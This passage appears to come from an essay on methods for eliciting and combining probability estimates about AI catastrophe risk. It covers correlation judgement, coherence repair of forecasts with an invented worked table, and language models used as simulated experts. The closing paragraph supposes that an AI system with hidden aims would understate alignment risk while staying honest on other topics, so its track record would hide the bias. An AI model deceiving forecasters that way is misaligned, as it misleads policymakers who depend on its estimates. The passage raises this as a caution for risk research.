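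There was more agreement that the field should have several models instead of one. Similar results from models with different assumptions give some reason for confidence, while differences show which assumptions matter. Two models could give different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank one safeguard above another, which may be all a policymaker needs. Weather forecasters also weight each model by how well it has predicted, but nobody could do this for catastrophe because no model has a record. Similar results are also weaker evidence if the models share a mistake, and at present most of them assume independence.

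### How well people judge links

Whether experts could supply forty-five correlations depends on how well people judge correlations. *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking for them in two experiments. Asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate method, and participants found it less difficult than the alternatives. Familiarity with the variables and training both helped somewhat. These results are encouraging, but the researchers could check the answers against data, and nobody has data on the correlation between the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments.

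People do less well when a question has a causal direction. In *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked participants to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Many participants said they were equal, but most of those who saw a difference thought the first was higher. People seem to find it easier to reason from causes to effects than from effects to causes. If so, a survey should ask for the chance of regulation given an incident, and use the answer to calculate the chance of an incident given regulation.

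Even good estimates of the correlations between separate pairs of variables may be inconsistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Three specialists who each estimate one pair may not respect that limit, so whoever combines their estimates has to check that they are consistent.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

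The person who combines the estimates can accept contradictions instead of preventing them, then look for the nearest set of probabilities that contains none. *Aggregating Disparate Estimates of Chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) proposed this method. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) developed a version for judges who choose to answer only some of the questions. This version suits a composite question because a political scientist can skip the questions about alignment.

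In the invented example below, three people give four probabilities between them, and nobody answers every question.

| Event | Who answers | Answer | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation passes | Political scientist | 30% | 30% |
| Regulation passes and alignment fails | Alignment researcher | 6% | 8% |
| Regulation doesn't pass and alignment fails | Alignment researcher | 15% | 17% |
| Alignment fails | Generalist forecaster | 27% | 25% |

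The researcher's two figures add up to 21%, but the forecaster says 27%. "Nearest" here means the smallest sum of squared changes, so the repair splits the 6-point gap evenly among the three answers. The political scientist's figure is consistent with the others and stays as it is. A judge's conditional probabilities can go into the same calculation, since a 20% chance of failure given regulation means that the second row is a fifth of the first.

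With many events, there are too many combinations to search completely. Osherson and Vardi used a random search. Predd and colleagues repaired small groups of related answers one at a time, which is much faster but may leave some contradictions between distant groups.

A mathematical result supports the method. If the answers are unconditional probabilities and accuracy is measured by the sum of squared errors, the repaired set is more accurate than the original whatever happens. In the example, the sum falls by 0.0012 whether alignment fails with regulation, fails without it, or holds. That improvement is very small, and the guarantee covers only the total error, not each estimate. If the researcher was right about 6% and 15%, the repair has made her figures worse to reach a compromise with a generalist.

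Weights reduce that problem. If each of the researcher's answers counts four times as much as the forecaster's, the forecaster's figure falls by 4 points to 23%, and the researcher's rise by only 1 point each, to 7% and 16%. Somebody then has to choose the weights. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) calculate them from the answers, for instance by giving more weight to people who contradict themselves less. They tested this on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, and weighted repair was more accurate than repair with equal weights.

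An election is a favourable test because the events resolve within months and thousands of people know something about all of them. When three specialists each answer about a different field, there may be few contradictions to find. For example, the alignment researcher's figures might rest on an unstated forecast of the law that doesn't contradict any number the political scientist gives, so the repair would leave it in place. Overlapping questions expose such assumptions, so an assembler who plans to use this method should ask specialists for a few probabilities outside their own field after all, and give those answers little weight.

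### AI systems as forecasters

All these methods need more answers than specialists have time to give, so researchers have begun to ask AI systems. A language model can fill in a cross-impact matrix or answer for every case on a handover list within minutes, and it was trained on some text from every field involved. Jackson and colleagues note that people who know both a risk domain and AI well are very rare, and that general forecasters, the usual substitute, may not be able to judge how an AI capability affects one step of a cyberattack.

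Researchers have used language models as simulated experts alongside human ones, both in the Murray method and in its application to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that some simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known results. But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If humans put three risks at 1%, 2% and 3%, and a language model's estimates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's figures is ten times the human one.

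Other tests in their review had mixed results. AutoElicit turned a language model's knowledge into starting estimates for statistical models, but its developers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, which are much better defined than most questions about AI risk. Another group found that language models favour situations that are common in their training data, and that different models give different answers. In a study of cyber risk, a language model's estimates were internally consistent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that they were accurate. The human experts disagreed, so it wasn't clear what to compare the estimates with.

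Conditional answers can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tests AI forecasters on sets of logically related questions. One check uses the chain rule. A forecaster that gives A a 50% chance, B given A a 40% chance, and both together a 30% chance has contradicted itself, because 50% × 40% is 20%. The paper measures the gap by how much a trader could earn from it without risk. Forecasters with smaller gaps also tended to predict real events more accurately.

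An assembler could use this check on an AI system's answers about regulation, deployment and alignment before relying on them. Passing would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster with no knowledge of AI could give perfectly consistent answers by treating every event as an independent coin toss. The correlation between consistency and accuracy also comes from questions that resolve soon, so it may not hold for questions about catastrophe.

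Asking one language model to play several specialists doesn't produce independent opinions. If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.2 independent experts. The five will probably also agree about how the fields fit together, because they share the same training, and someone combining their estimates could easily mistake this for the consensus that human panels have to negotiate.

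Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the systems that supply the estimates are built in the same way as the systems whose risks they estimate. They want human experts to remain involved, and expect policymakers to trust a language model's estimates less than an expert's, even when they are as good. Circularity is worst for estimates of alignment failure, because an AI system with hidden aims would have a reason to understate the chance that AI systems have hidden aims. Its forecasts about chips, elections and growth could still be honest, so a good record on those topics would not reveal the bias.
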